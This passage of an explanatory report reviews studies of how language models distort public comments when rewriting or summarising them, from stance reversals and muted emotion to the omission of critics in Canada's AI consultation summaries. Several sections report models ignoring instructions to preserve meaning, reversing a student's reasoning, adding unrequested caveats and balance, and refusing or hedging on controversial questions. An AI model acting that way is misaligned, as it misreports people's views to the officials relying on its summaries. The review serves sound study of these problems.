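| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Reversals distort totals more than refusals do, because each reversal takes a comment from one side and adds it to the other. If a consultation on a feminist policy drew equal numbers of comments for and against, a summarising tool that reversed comments at Gemma's rates would make about 80% appear to be in favour. At GPT-5.6 Luna's rates, the figure would be 59%.

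Some of the reversals are misreadings. One tweet read "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by the hashtag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model took this literally and wrote an earnest warning that ended in #ClimateAction. Another tweet, written to encourage a friend, included "We all know #AbortionIsMurder", and Llama 3.1 8B turned it into a tribute to a strong woman, with the hashtag #ProChoice. Residents also use sarcasm, though a letter of several paragraphs gives a model more context than a tweet does.

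### How far the shifts can be trusted

Part of the measured change may come from the scoring. A score near 1 means the classifiers are confident that a text is in favour, not necessarily that the opinion is strongly held. A tidier post with an obvious hashtag is easier to classify, so good editing alone could raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores. But it would not move both groups in the same direction, so it can't explain the average shift on a topic.

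Classification errors also inflate the reversal rates. The classifiers mislabelled the stance of about 18% of human posts on feminism. The researchers started only with posts the classifiers had labelled correctly, but the classifiers could still mislabel the rewritten versions. Many of the reversals in GPT-5.6 Luna's 18.8% could therefore be classifier errors, but Gemma's 60.8% is too high to explain that way.

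Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human judges would be a useful check. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human judges to study a related question in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. Their 1,501 writers each gave an opinion on a political proposition and wrote a paragraph about it. A model then wrote another paragraph from the writer's material, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs came from a model, rated them on 29 dimensions. As the title indicates, AI assistance distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions, even after this editing. Residents don't normally get to edit a council's summary of their comments.

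The models' own stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in the average shifts. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement on each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored it in the same way as the posts. The correlation between these scores and the average shifts was 0.41, which gives about 0.17 when squared. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their rewrites made posts more hostile to it. An institution that picks a model for its neutral score on a political questionnaire therefore learns fairly little about how the model will change residents' comments.

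When the team told Gemma 3 12B that it supported conservative views, its shift in favour of abortion weakened, and more strongly conservative wording reversed it. This is some evidence that the scores measure opinions. It also means that a sentence in a consultation tool's system prompt could bias the results, intentionally or not.

Findings about rewriting may not apply to summarising, because the two tasks differ considerably. A post-improvement tool writes in the user's voice and is meant to appeal to an audience, and one of the three requests asked for a more engaging post. A summary reports residents' views in the third person, so there is less reason to make supporters sound enthusiastic, and the model can write "opponents said" without appearing to agree with them. However, the models in this experiment worked on one short text at a time, with clear instructions to keep its meaning.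 A summariser has to compress hundreds of comments at once, which creates more opportunities for the meaning to change.

### A simple formula for the pull

To study what such shifts do over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a model's effect with a straight line:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*.

Here *x* is the opinion in the human text and *f*(*x*) is the opinion after the model has processed it. The neutral point *ν* (nu) is the one opinion that the model leaves unchanged. The weight of the original opinion is *m*, which lies between 0 and 1. If *m* is close to 1, the model changes the opinion very little, and if it is close to 0, every opinion comes out near *ν*.

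With *m* = 0.8 and *ν* = 0.7, values chosen for illustration, an opponent moves from 0.1 to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 in the summary. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula three times, as might happen in a tool that summarises each letter, then each topic, then the whole consultation.

| Original opinion | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strongly against) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
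| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 (the neutral point) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 (strongly in favour) | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In one step, the strong opponent moves by 0.12 and the strong supporter by only 0.04, because the opponent starts three times as far from the neutral point. A reader who checked only whether both had become milder might miss this unequal treatment. After three steps, the opponent sounds almost undecided, while the supporter is still clearly a supporter. The distance between them has roughly halved, from 0.8 to 0.41.

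The neutral point need not be 0.5, and its position determines which side the model favours. If *ν* is 0.5, the model would weaken the views of opponents and supporters equally when they are equally far from the middle. With *ν* close to 1, it would make nearly all supporters sound stronger and nearly all opponents sound weaker. The formula always puts the new opinion between the old one and *ν*, so *ν* must be at least 0.97 for the feminist tweet that rose from 0.70 to 0.97. Real shifts are less linear than the formula, and Tsirtsis and colleagues instead used curves fitted to the data for their simulations.

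Those simulations concern social networks, where people read each other's rewritten posts and adjust their own views. Each person holds on to their original opinion with some weight *λ* (lambda), called stubbornness, and gives the remaining weight to what they read. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion ends up moving by the average one-off shift multiplied by

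(1 − *λ*) / [*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)].

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. In an evenly divided population, the one-off shift would be 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04 and the eventual shift about 0.064. Simulations of opinion on abortion used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let Gemma edit their posts. In these simulations, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

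Such feedback occurs in online deliberations, where people read a model's summary of the discussion and then write again, but not in ordinary consultations, where residents write once and see the summary only later, if at all. In the large deliberations that Enríquez and colleagues propose, a small shift in each round could therefore change what participants believe, and nobody could undo that by going back to the original comments.

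### Messages relayed a hundred times

The formula predicts that repeated processing brings different texts closer together. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, observed this with real text in a version of the telephone game. They gave a model a message and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, then passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and so on for 100 steps. At the end, they asked for a version for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times, always with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

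Emotion weakened sharply, and disgust weakened most. The researchers wrote five posts in the voice of someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle for a new one. Each post gave the same facts but expressed a different emotion (anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope). Another model rated how strongly each text conveyed each emotion, from 0 to 5. In the posts that began as disgusted, disgust fell from 5.0 to 1.57 over the 100 steps. The rater also chose the main emotion of each text. At the end, it chose disgust for only 4% of these posts, hope for 61% and anxiety for 33%.

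Most of this loss had happened by the tenth step, when the researchers first measured it. Only 16% of the disgusted posts still counted as disgusted at that point. The researchers give no figure for disgust after one step, which would be the most useful number for a consultation, where a comment passes through perhaps two to four steps. The 100-step result indicates how the model tends to change a text, but it overstates how much a resident's letter would change.

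The change from disgust to hope is probably partly due to the example. Once the model dropped the revulsion at the old employer, the text was mainly about a new job in a new city, which sounds hopeful. The rater also had to pick one of the five emotions, so even a text with hardly any emotion would get a label. A comment about a hostel or a mosque contains no good news like a new job, so without its disgust it would more likely read as flat. The experiment is still relevant to controversial comments, because many people express moral objections to a practice or a group in the language of disgust. In this case, the model removed the disgust from a post about a job, which didn't involve a religion or a minority.

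The relay preserved anger and anxiety much better. After 100 steps, the rater still classed 94% of the angry posts as angry and 96% of the anxious ones as anxious. The single rewrite for a human reader then cut the angry share to 59% and the anxious share to 27%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. A consultation summary is also written for a human reader, so it resembles this last step more than the 100 before it. But the model was rewriting messages that had already been through the whole chain, and a resident's original letter might keep more of its emotion.

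In another series, the posts differed in emotional intensity, and the most intense ones lost the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, a post full of capitals and exclamation marks fell from 6.75 to 3.65. A less extreme but still excited post fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a post that fell from 3.16 to 1.83, so a reader of the final versions could no longer tell which author had felt more strongly. When all five posts were passed on together in one text, as comments are in a summary, the gap between the most and least intense passages shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29.

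Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction partly explains the milder wording. A person asked to pass on the important parts of a message about a new job might also keep the city and drop the exclamation marks. Officials who want to know how residents feel would have to ask for that explicitly, because a model asked for the important parts may leave feelings out.

Repeated relaying made tentative texts more assertive and confident texts less so. The team wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and scored their certainty from 0 to 10. The scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, and after 100 relays all ten were around 4.4. A resident who writes "I may be wrong, but the bridge looks unsafe" could therefore appear surer than they are. In a separate test with a news article about a library renovation, about half or more of the hedging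 phrases, such as "likely to increase", were gone after a single relay. Claims made by people in the article, such as a councillor's view that the timetable was unrealistic, disappeared just as fast.

Attribution also weakened over the chain. One text presented three perspectives on data privacy as views held by different people, but the model tended to turn them into "pillars" or "dimensions" of a framework. On average, fewer than one of the three original perspectives survived, and the share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. A council that reads "the issue involves three considerations" would not learn from it that residents disagree.

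In the relay, the model did not generally favour one side of an argument. Each text gave two arguments for and two against a policy, either apartment buildings in suburban neighbourhoods or a controversial speaker at a university. The model kept 19% of the key content of the arguments for and 20% of the content of those against. It kept 25% for strong arguments and 14% for weak ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a different result, but their tweets were blunt and one-sided, whereas the relay's arguments were polite, balanced and of similar length. Bluntness may make a view more prone to a directional shift, although neither experiment varied it while holding the argument constant.

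Readers noticed only some of the damage. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original texts or the final versions. The emotional posts seemed less genuine after the relay, and the average rating for an intense post fell from 6.02 to 4.74 out of 7. But people found both the tentative and the confident versions of the text about sweeteners more credible after the relay. An official who has only the summary may likewise take its even tone as a sign of reliability.

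### Essays that became more neutral and more emotional

Models don't always mute emotion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found more emotional language and some loss of opinion after editing. One experiment covered writing with a model and another covered revising finished essays, and their results did not agree.

In the writing experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked and gave the other 45 no model. About half of the 55 relied on the model heavily, and the rest used it for information or advice, or not at all. A model then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who had no model. This is a relative increase,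 so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without a model, about 51 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with them as everyone else.

The study randomly assigned access to a model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness might have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and their essays would have been more neutral even without one. The result is consistent with models producing more neutral text when they compose it, but we can't tell from it how much of the neutrality came from the model.

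The revision experiment avoids this problem because the students had already written down their opinions. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They counted words that a standard dictionary associates with particular emotions. The students' revisions changed these counts by less than 5% in most categories. In the models' general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%.

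A count of emotional words does not measure the same thing as the ratings in the relay experiments. The count probably includes words like "fatal" and "benefit", which a writer can use without sounding upset or pleased. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, which removes much of the "I" and "my" that make a complaint personal, so a text can contain more emotional words but convey less of its author's feeling. The tasks also differed. A model improving an opinion piece may well add forceful words because the piece is supposed to persuade, while a model passing on the important parts of a message has a reason to delete them. A consultation summary is closer to the second task, so a model writing one is more likely to mute emotion than to exaggerate it.

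Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and used 40–87% more adjectives. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit kept part of the conclusion but reversed the reason for it. If a tool made the same kind of change to a resident's letter, a check on whether the resident was for or against the plan would not catch it.

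Both studies involve people who wanted help with their writing, which is a different task from summarising. The finding that applies best to summaries is that models did not reliably follow instructions to preserve meaning or change only the grammar. Consultation tools depend on similar instructions.

### Remarks that the model adds

Added remarks change a view without altering the author's words, and they can also replace the view. One tweet used by Tsirtsis and colleagues said that Jesus "wasn't real". Gemma 3 12B "improved" it into a statement that his impact on history is undeniable "whether you believe in his divinity or not". The new version omits the original claim and reads like the balancing sentence that usually follows a controversial one.

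A single line in the instructions can change which side such additions favour. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok gives readers background to a post. They could reproduce the feature because X has published the instructions it gives Grok. They asked for three points of context on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and repeated this five times, producing 1,170 statements. GPT-5.4 classified each statement as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

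For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post's view, 10% opposed it and most were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's view and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points. They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Without the guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant.

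The audit covers only one topic and 78 posts from 2016, and "Explain this post", unlike a summary, is meant to add context. But it shows that people who write instructions can make a model's additions one-sided, even without naming a side. A council that asks its tool to "correct misinformation" or "provide balance" would risk the same problem. The guideline that asked Grok for directly relevant background was more useful because it made more of the statements neutral.

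Models also add balance when nobody asks for it. Emillie de Keulenaar calls the result "moderate speech", meaning language that avoids offence, aims at neutrality and shows an appreciation of complexity. *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech* (de Keulenaar, 2025) tested eight versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier, on 526 of the most controversial questions from various sections of the discussion site Reddit. It mattered how risky automatic moderation tools rated each question and how controversial the question was on Reddit.

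Models tended to refuse risky questions or answer them in normative language, which tells the user what is acceptable. Their answers to controversial questions were much less consistent in tone. An earlier version of the study, which used 250 questions and which de Keulenaar presented in 2024, describes these answers as "defusive". A model might answer that it had no view, set out both sides diplomatically, use academic language or, occasionally, answer emphatically, and its position could change from one answer to the next. De Keulenaar suggests that controversy is harder for developers to handle than risk, because no classifier can determine the acceptable answer in advance.

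Newer models seem to rely even more on caveats. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests in which six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were asked about restricted books. They declined to answer in 0.07% of the tests, or about 29 times. The amount of warning and hedging varied with the type of book and, to a large extent, with how the researchers framed the question. If consultation tools behave similarly, an operator who counts refusals will find almost none and may wrongly conclude that controversial comments come through unchanged.

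However, answering a question is a different task from summarising a comment. Someone who asks a model whether a religion oppresses women wants to know what is true or what people think about it. The best answer may give several views, and doing so misreports nobody's position. But if a resident asserts that the religion oppresses women, the same balancing sentence in a summary adds a caveat to the resident's position. De Keulenaar's results therefore show that models use a stock of defusing phrases on controversial subjects, but not how often those phrases get into summaries.

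The rate could be much lower in summaries, because a request to summarise makes it clear that the opinions belong to somebody else, and a short word limit leaves little room for caveats. It could also stay high if the subject alone triggers caveats, as single words seem to trigger some refusals. Framing had a strong effect in the tests on restricted books, which gives some reason for optimism, since a summarising tool can explicitly present every comment as a resident's view. A direct test would give a model the same sentence once as a question to answer and once as a comment to summarise, then count the remarks in each output that have no source in the original.

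## Views that disappear from the summary

A view can disappear simply because a summary is short, even without a refusal, a filter or a change of wording. In October 2025 Canada's government asked the public how to make artificial intelligence safe and trustworthy, and it later summarised the answers on that topic in six sentences. There were 2,757 usable responses in English, or about 460 for each sentence. Any summary that short leaves out most of what people wrote, whoever writes it. The important question is whether some kinds of view are more likely to be left out than others.

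### How a summary selects

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on a bypass and the summary has room for six points. A writer who picks the six most common will include the noise that 300 people mentioned and leave out the badger sett that 20 mentioned, even if a court could stop the project because of the sett. A model with no safety training would probably make the same choice if asked for the main themes.

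Unusual wording adds to the risk. Software that groups comments by similarity may misplace a common objection if someone expresses it through a story about a grandfather's farm. If the software then names each group based on its most typical comments, those at the edge have no influence on the name.

Some tools also select which comments the model reads, because long inputs cost money. According to *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), selection methods often focus on removing repetition and do not explicitly preserve the spread of opinion. The request given to the model also affects which opinions the summary covers. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a technique in which a model works out how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. This can improve the coverage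 of minority opinions in larger models, but it works less consistently in smaller ones.

Categories that experts choose in advance can hide a lot of variety, even on a mundane subject. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments about which foods American shops must stock if they accept food benefits. When the models could name each comment's main argument freely, they used between 137 and 237 labels on average, and all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of the comments. When the researchers then gave them 17 categories drawn up by experts, the number of labels fell to about 15 and full agreement rose to 29.9%.

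Even with the list, the models chose the same theme as a human reader only 41–70% of the time, but agreed on whether a comment supported the rule 91–93% of the time. An agency that checked only support and opposition would think its tool was accurate and miss how many arguments it had put under the wrong theme. Because the comments were about groceries, safety training is unlikely to explain these errors.

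Officials also choose which comments to address. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on American federal rules for *DOCKET* and used models to match them with agencies' published responses. They could link about 18% of the comments to a response. When they grouped near-identical comments, they found a response for between 27% and 87% of the groups, depending on the agency. These figures do not measure what officials ignored, because an agency may read a comment without answering it and the matching may have missed some answers. Still, agencies' replies fall far short of covering every comment, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model's summary to mention every one.

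### Canada's consultation on artificial intelligence

The most detailed study of omission in a real consultation examines Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department, asked 26 questions and received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants. It published its findings on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

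ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how a survey program and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorted the answers into themes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and required the system to categorise at least 90% of answers correctly. Outside experts advised on how to search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED then paraphrased some of the output in its report and copied some word for word.

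*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares the official summaries with the original responses on two of the eight topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. Mahajan first removed responses in French, responses of fewer than five words, near-duplicates and irrelevant text. That left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust, from 2,861 people, of whom 2,392 answered on both topics. The official summary of each topic has six sentences.

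Mahajan turned every response and every summary sentence into an embedding. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. A response's coverage is its similarity to the closest of the six sentences:

*c*(*i*) = max{cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₁), …, cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₆)}.

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of response *i*, and *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the embeddings of the sentences. If a response scores 0.52 with one sentence and less with the other five, its coverage is 0.52. Average coverage was 0.514 on education and 0.533 on trust.

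Like the similarity measure that Kim and colleagues used, coverage shows whether two texts share a subject, not whether the summary reports what the person said. Mahajan also acknowledges that coverage cannot distinguish a softened claim from an omitted one. The phrase "concerns about job displacement" softens a claim that AI will destroy the teaching profession. Because the two are only moderately similar, the claim's coverage would be modest even though the summary had not omitted it.

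### The comparison with random participants

To test whether the averages were low, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary and recalculated everyone's coverage. Across 2,000 draws, the average was 0.565 on education and 0.579 on trust. The official summaries' averages were 9.1% and 8.0% lower than those of the random responses.

But the comparison favours the random responses. Each one combined a person's answers to up to three questions, so six responses usually contain more material than six sentences. Participants' responses are also similar in style, whereas the summary is in the third-person prose of a government report, and embeddings pick up some differences in style. The gap is also less certain than Mahajan's p-value of under 0.001 implies. The official averages are about two standard deviations below the random ones, and if the random draws followed a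 normal distribution, nearly 2% of them would score as low.

Mahajan also used the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The distance between the responses and the official summary was 0.706 on education and 0.684 on trust, compared with averages of 0.671 and 0.665 for random draws. On trust, the difference is less than one standard deviation of the random draws, so it is weak evidence. Six responses that a program chose to be as representative as possible were closer, at 0.594 and 0.580. Six texts can therefore cover the range of responses more evenly than ISED's summary did, although six quotations would not make a usable report.

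### Which views the summaries missed

Mahajan counts a response as excluded if its coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of the responses on education and 15.3% of those on trust. We can learn almost nothing from these overall rates, because about 15.9% of values in any normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. A much better summary would therefore "exclude" about as many people. Moving the cut-off to half a standard deviation below the average raises the education rate to 31.8%, close to the 30.9% expected in a normal distribution.

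The differences between groups of responses are more informative. Mahajan used software to sort the responses into nine clusters on education and seven on trust. A model then named each cluster based on its ten most typical responses. The table compares the worst-covered clusters with some of the best-covered.

| Topic | Cluster | Responses | Average coverage | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
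| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 0.325 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 0.401 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 0.422 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.576 | 0.7% |
| Education | AI Integration in Education Systems | 357 | 0.573 | 0.3% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.705 | 0.0% |
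| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building Trust through Education and Regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly excluded dissent, and the worst-covered cluster on each topic does consist of critics. But the summaries covered other critics almost completely. Only 0.7% of the responses that were sceptical of AI in education fell below the cut-off. On trust, the same was true of at most 2.4% of the 415 responses in another cluster, labelled "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness". This limit comes from subtracting the excluded responses in the table's trust clusters from the total of 422, which leaves about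 ten for the two remaining clusters. The summary also apparently missed half of a cluster that favoured transparency and regulation, although the summary's first two sentences are about transparency, accountability, certification and audits.

On trust, a cluster's size explains the pattern about as well as its opinions do. The three badly covered clusters are the three smallest, and coverage gets worse as they get smaller. The smallest made up 7% of the responses, so it would have received less than half a sentence if ISED had divided the six sentences proportionally. Size can't explain the results on education, where the largest cluster, the opponents of AI in society, had an exclusion rate of 40.3%.

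Relevance may explain part of the education result. The government asked which skills people need, how to improve their understanding of AI and how to give everyone access to that learning. Judging by the labels, people who were sceptical of AI in education were answering these questions, while people who opposed AI in society were rejecting the premise. An editor might reasonably put opposition to AI in society in another section, and ISED's report does describe respondents elsewhere as divided between optimism and scepticism. Mahajan compared each response only with the six sentences on its own topic, so a view that ISED reported in another section still counts as missing. But consultations seldom include a question for people who reject their premise.

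About a third of the responses on trust were in the clusters labelled rejection, scepticism or distrust. The official summary ends with a sentence reporting that "many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation, but a reader can't tell whether "many" means 5% of respondents or half of them.

ISED gave no numbers for any theme, so BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the responses. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts don't measure opinion, since a company may call its own product "ethical", but even rough counts would have helped readers see how common each subject was.

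The scepticism is missing from ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a web page that condenses the report further. Its three points on trust are to require transparency and oversight, address key risks, and enforce compliance while expanding public knowledge of AI. An official who read only this page would learn that Canadians want safeguards, but not that many strongly distrust the technology.

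### Short responses, confident wording and lost concepts

Mahajan also estimated how the form of a response affected its coverage by comparing responses that had a trait with similar responses that lacked it. The method combines a model of which responses have the trait with a model of coverage. Its estimate is sound if either model is right and nothing unmeasured affects both the trait and the coverage. Mahajan doubts the second condition, because education or policy expertise could affect both, and so does not treat the results as strictly causal.

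| Trait of the response | Effect on coverage, education | Effect on coverage, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Among the shortest fifth | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Far from the centre of its cluster | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| Assertive wording | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| Hedged wording | +0.003 | +0.014 |

These effects are small compared with the differences between clusters, which reach 0.38 on education. The penalty for short responses still matters for offensive views, because blunt comments are often short. A summary may omit an offensive comment partly because the comment is short, whatever the model has learned about offensive text.

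Assertive wording raised coverage, but Mahajan identified it partly by words such as "must", "essential" and "critical", which are common in government reports, so the result doesn't show that rude comments get higher coverage. In the discussion, Mahajan writes that people who use direct language get lower coverage, which contradicts the estimates.

The two summaries tended to miss the same people. Of those who answered on both topics, 154 fell below both cut-offs, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan attributes this partly to writing style. It could also reflect opinion, since someone who rejects AI altogether would probably say so on both topics.

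Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models. For 86–91% of responses, these agreed with the first model on whether the response was excluded. Since most responses are above the cut-off, unrelated classifications would agree about 73% of the time. The results for individual people are therefore rough, but the same clusters were at a disadvantage with all three models.

Mahajan also traced key phrases, because coverage does not measure whether a view lost its force. Software extracted more than 2,200 phrases from the responses on each topic and 30 from each summary. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary and 83% of those in the trust summary also occurred in responses. Only 13% of participants' phrases on education and 18% of those on trust occurred in the summaries. Almost any short summary would produce this imbalance, which Mahajan considers inconsistent with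 good-faith compression. For example, a summary made up of six sentences quoted word for word from participants would score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then judged whether the summaries had kept the strength of 20 matching concepts on each topic. It classified 15 as preserved on each topic. Of the rest, it classified all five on education and four on trust as softened, and one on trust as made more abstract. Softening mostly affected urgency, opposition and risk. The count excludes concepts that the summaries dropped entirely, and it depends on one model's judgement, repeated five times.

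The same model compared whole sentences with the responses closest to them. It rated four of the six education sentences as milder than those responses and one as matching them. It classified the sixth as a reversal because the official sentence ranked critical thinking above narrow technical training, whereas the people who wrote the closest responses wanted critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. That looks more like a weakened demand than a reversed one. The model's repeated judgements on trust were too inconsistent to use.

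### Models, instructions or officials

Mahajan's audit does not isolate the effect of safety training. It includes no summary by a base model or by a person working alone, and the official text had passed through a survey program, four models and ISED's staff. Mahajan attributes the missing views to language models' tendency to favour coherence and common patterns, but the audit can't test that explanation either. The missing views were also mostly criticisms of a technology, which safety training is unlikely to teach a model to avoid.

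Officials may have caused some of the loss themselves. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) examined another part of ISED's report, which summarises 32 papers from an expert task force that ISED had analysed in the same way as the public's responses. The experts disagreed on issues such as regulation, where some wanted to move quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found that the government's summary largely left out such disagreements and softened blunt advice into "government-speak".

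Geist also gave the 32 papers to ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. Judging by their summaries, the government had not given the public the full picture. Commercial models with ordinary safety training could evidently report these disagreements when asked. ISED's instructions may have led its models to omit them, or staff may have edited them out. The comparison is one critic's reading. It also doesn't show what the same models would do with offensive views, because expert papers are politer than many public comments.

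### How well 18 models represent minority opinions

Experiments can test summaries without involving officials. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing summaries. The researchers collected answers from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these answers. Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote down their own opinion on the question and rated, among other things, how well a summary represented it.

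The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its correlation with the human ratings was about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose model they compared it with reached about 0.20. Only one person rated each item, so noise in the human ratings probably explains part of the shortfall. The judge model's score for any single opinion is still unreliable, so averages over many opinions are more useful. The researchers used the judge model to compare 18 models, whose overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

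To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. In one, people belonged to the minority if they said that their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other relied on embeddings and a statistic called the local outlier factor, which compares the density of opinions around a given opinion *x* with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours:

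LOF(*x*) = the average, over the neighbours *y*, of (density around *y*) / (density around *x*).

A value well above 1 means that *x* is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers selected the 10% of opinions with the highest values within each stance on tariffs and each of eight topics on AI. An unusual reason for supporting tariffs could therefore count as a minority opinion even if most people supported tariffs.

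All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Most models also represented the statistical outliers less well, with an average gap of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. Given how the researchers scaled the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale, and 0.02 is less than 0.2. On average, the models represented minority opinions somewhat worse but did not erase them.

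Less than 10% of the people in either minority belonged to both. Some in the self-described minority were just unsure, such as a person who wanted more data on tariffs. One statistical outlier argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Neither definition was designed to find offensive views, and someone who holds an offensive view may well believe that most people secretly agree.

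The random group shows that the minority's small size alone does not explain the gap. The judge model might still give hesitant or odd opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The researchers tested no base models, so the results don't show whether or how safety training changed the gap.

### Street vendors and financial analysts

A summary might also treat a view differently because of who seems to hold it. To test this, Kim and colleagues signed comments with invented names and occupations. They used 16 names associated with different races and genders, each paired with both "street vendor" and "financial analyst", which made 32 signed versions of every comment. They also made an unsigned version of each comment, and versions of the weaker comments with added spelling and grammar mistakes. Eight models produced over 106,000 summaries from these comments.

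With so many summaries, the researchers could detect very small effects. Summaries of the street vendor's comments lost about 1% more of the meaning, used language about 0.7 school grades simpler, and were about 3% more positive in tone. A more positive tone could make a complaint sound milder, but the difference in tone depended on how the researchers worded the request, and their measure of tone was less reliable than the others. All eight models preserved less of the street vendor's meaning, by an average of about 0.9% for Google's models and 1.3% for Anthropic's. Race had no consistent effect, because the results changed with the particular names used.

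Kim and colleagues call these systems "base LLMs", meaning commercial models that no agency has customised. All of them had ordinary post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model without post-training would treat a street vendor's comment. The researchers offer two explanations for the difference. Models may have learned to associate professional status with credibility, or their training text may contain more financial analysts than street vendors discussing regulation. Models could pick up either pattern before safety training.

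Better-argued comments also tended to keep more of their meaning, while added spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. People who state a strong opinion without giving reasons may therefore lose more of it in the summary. In an exploratory analysis, the gap between the two occupations was wider for weaker comments.

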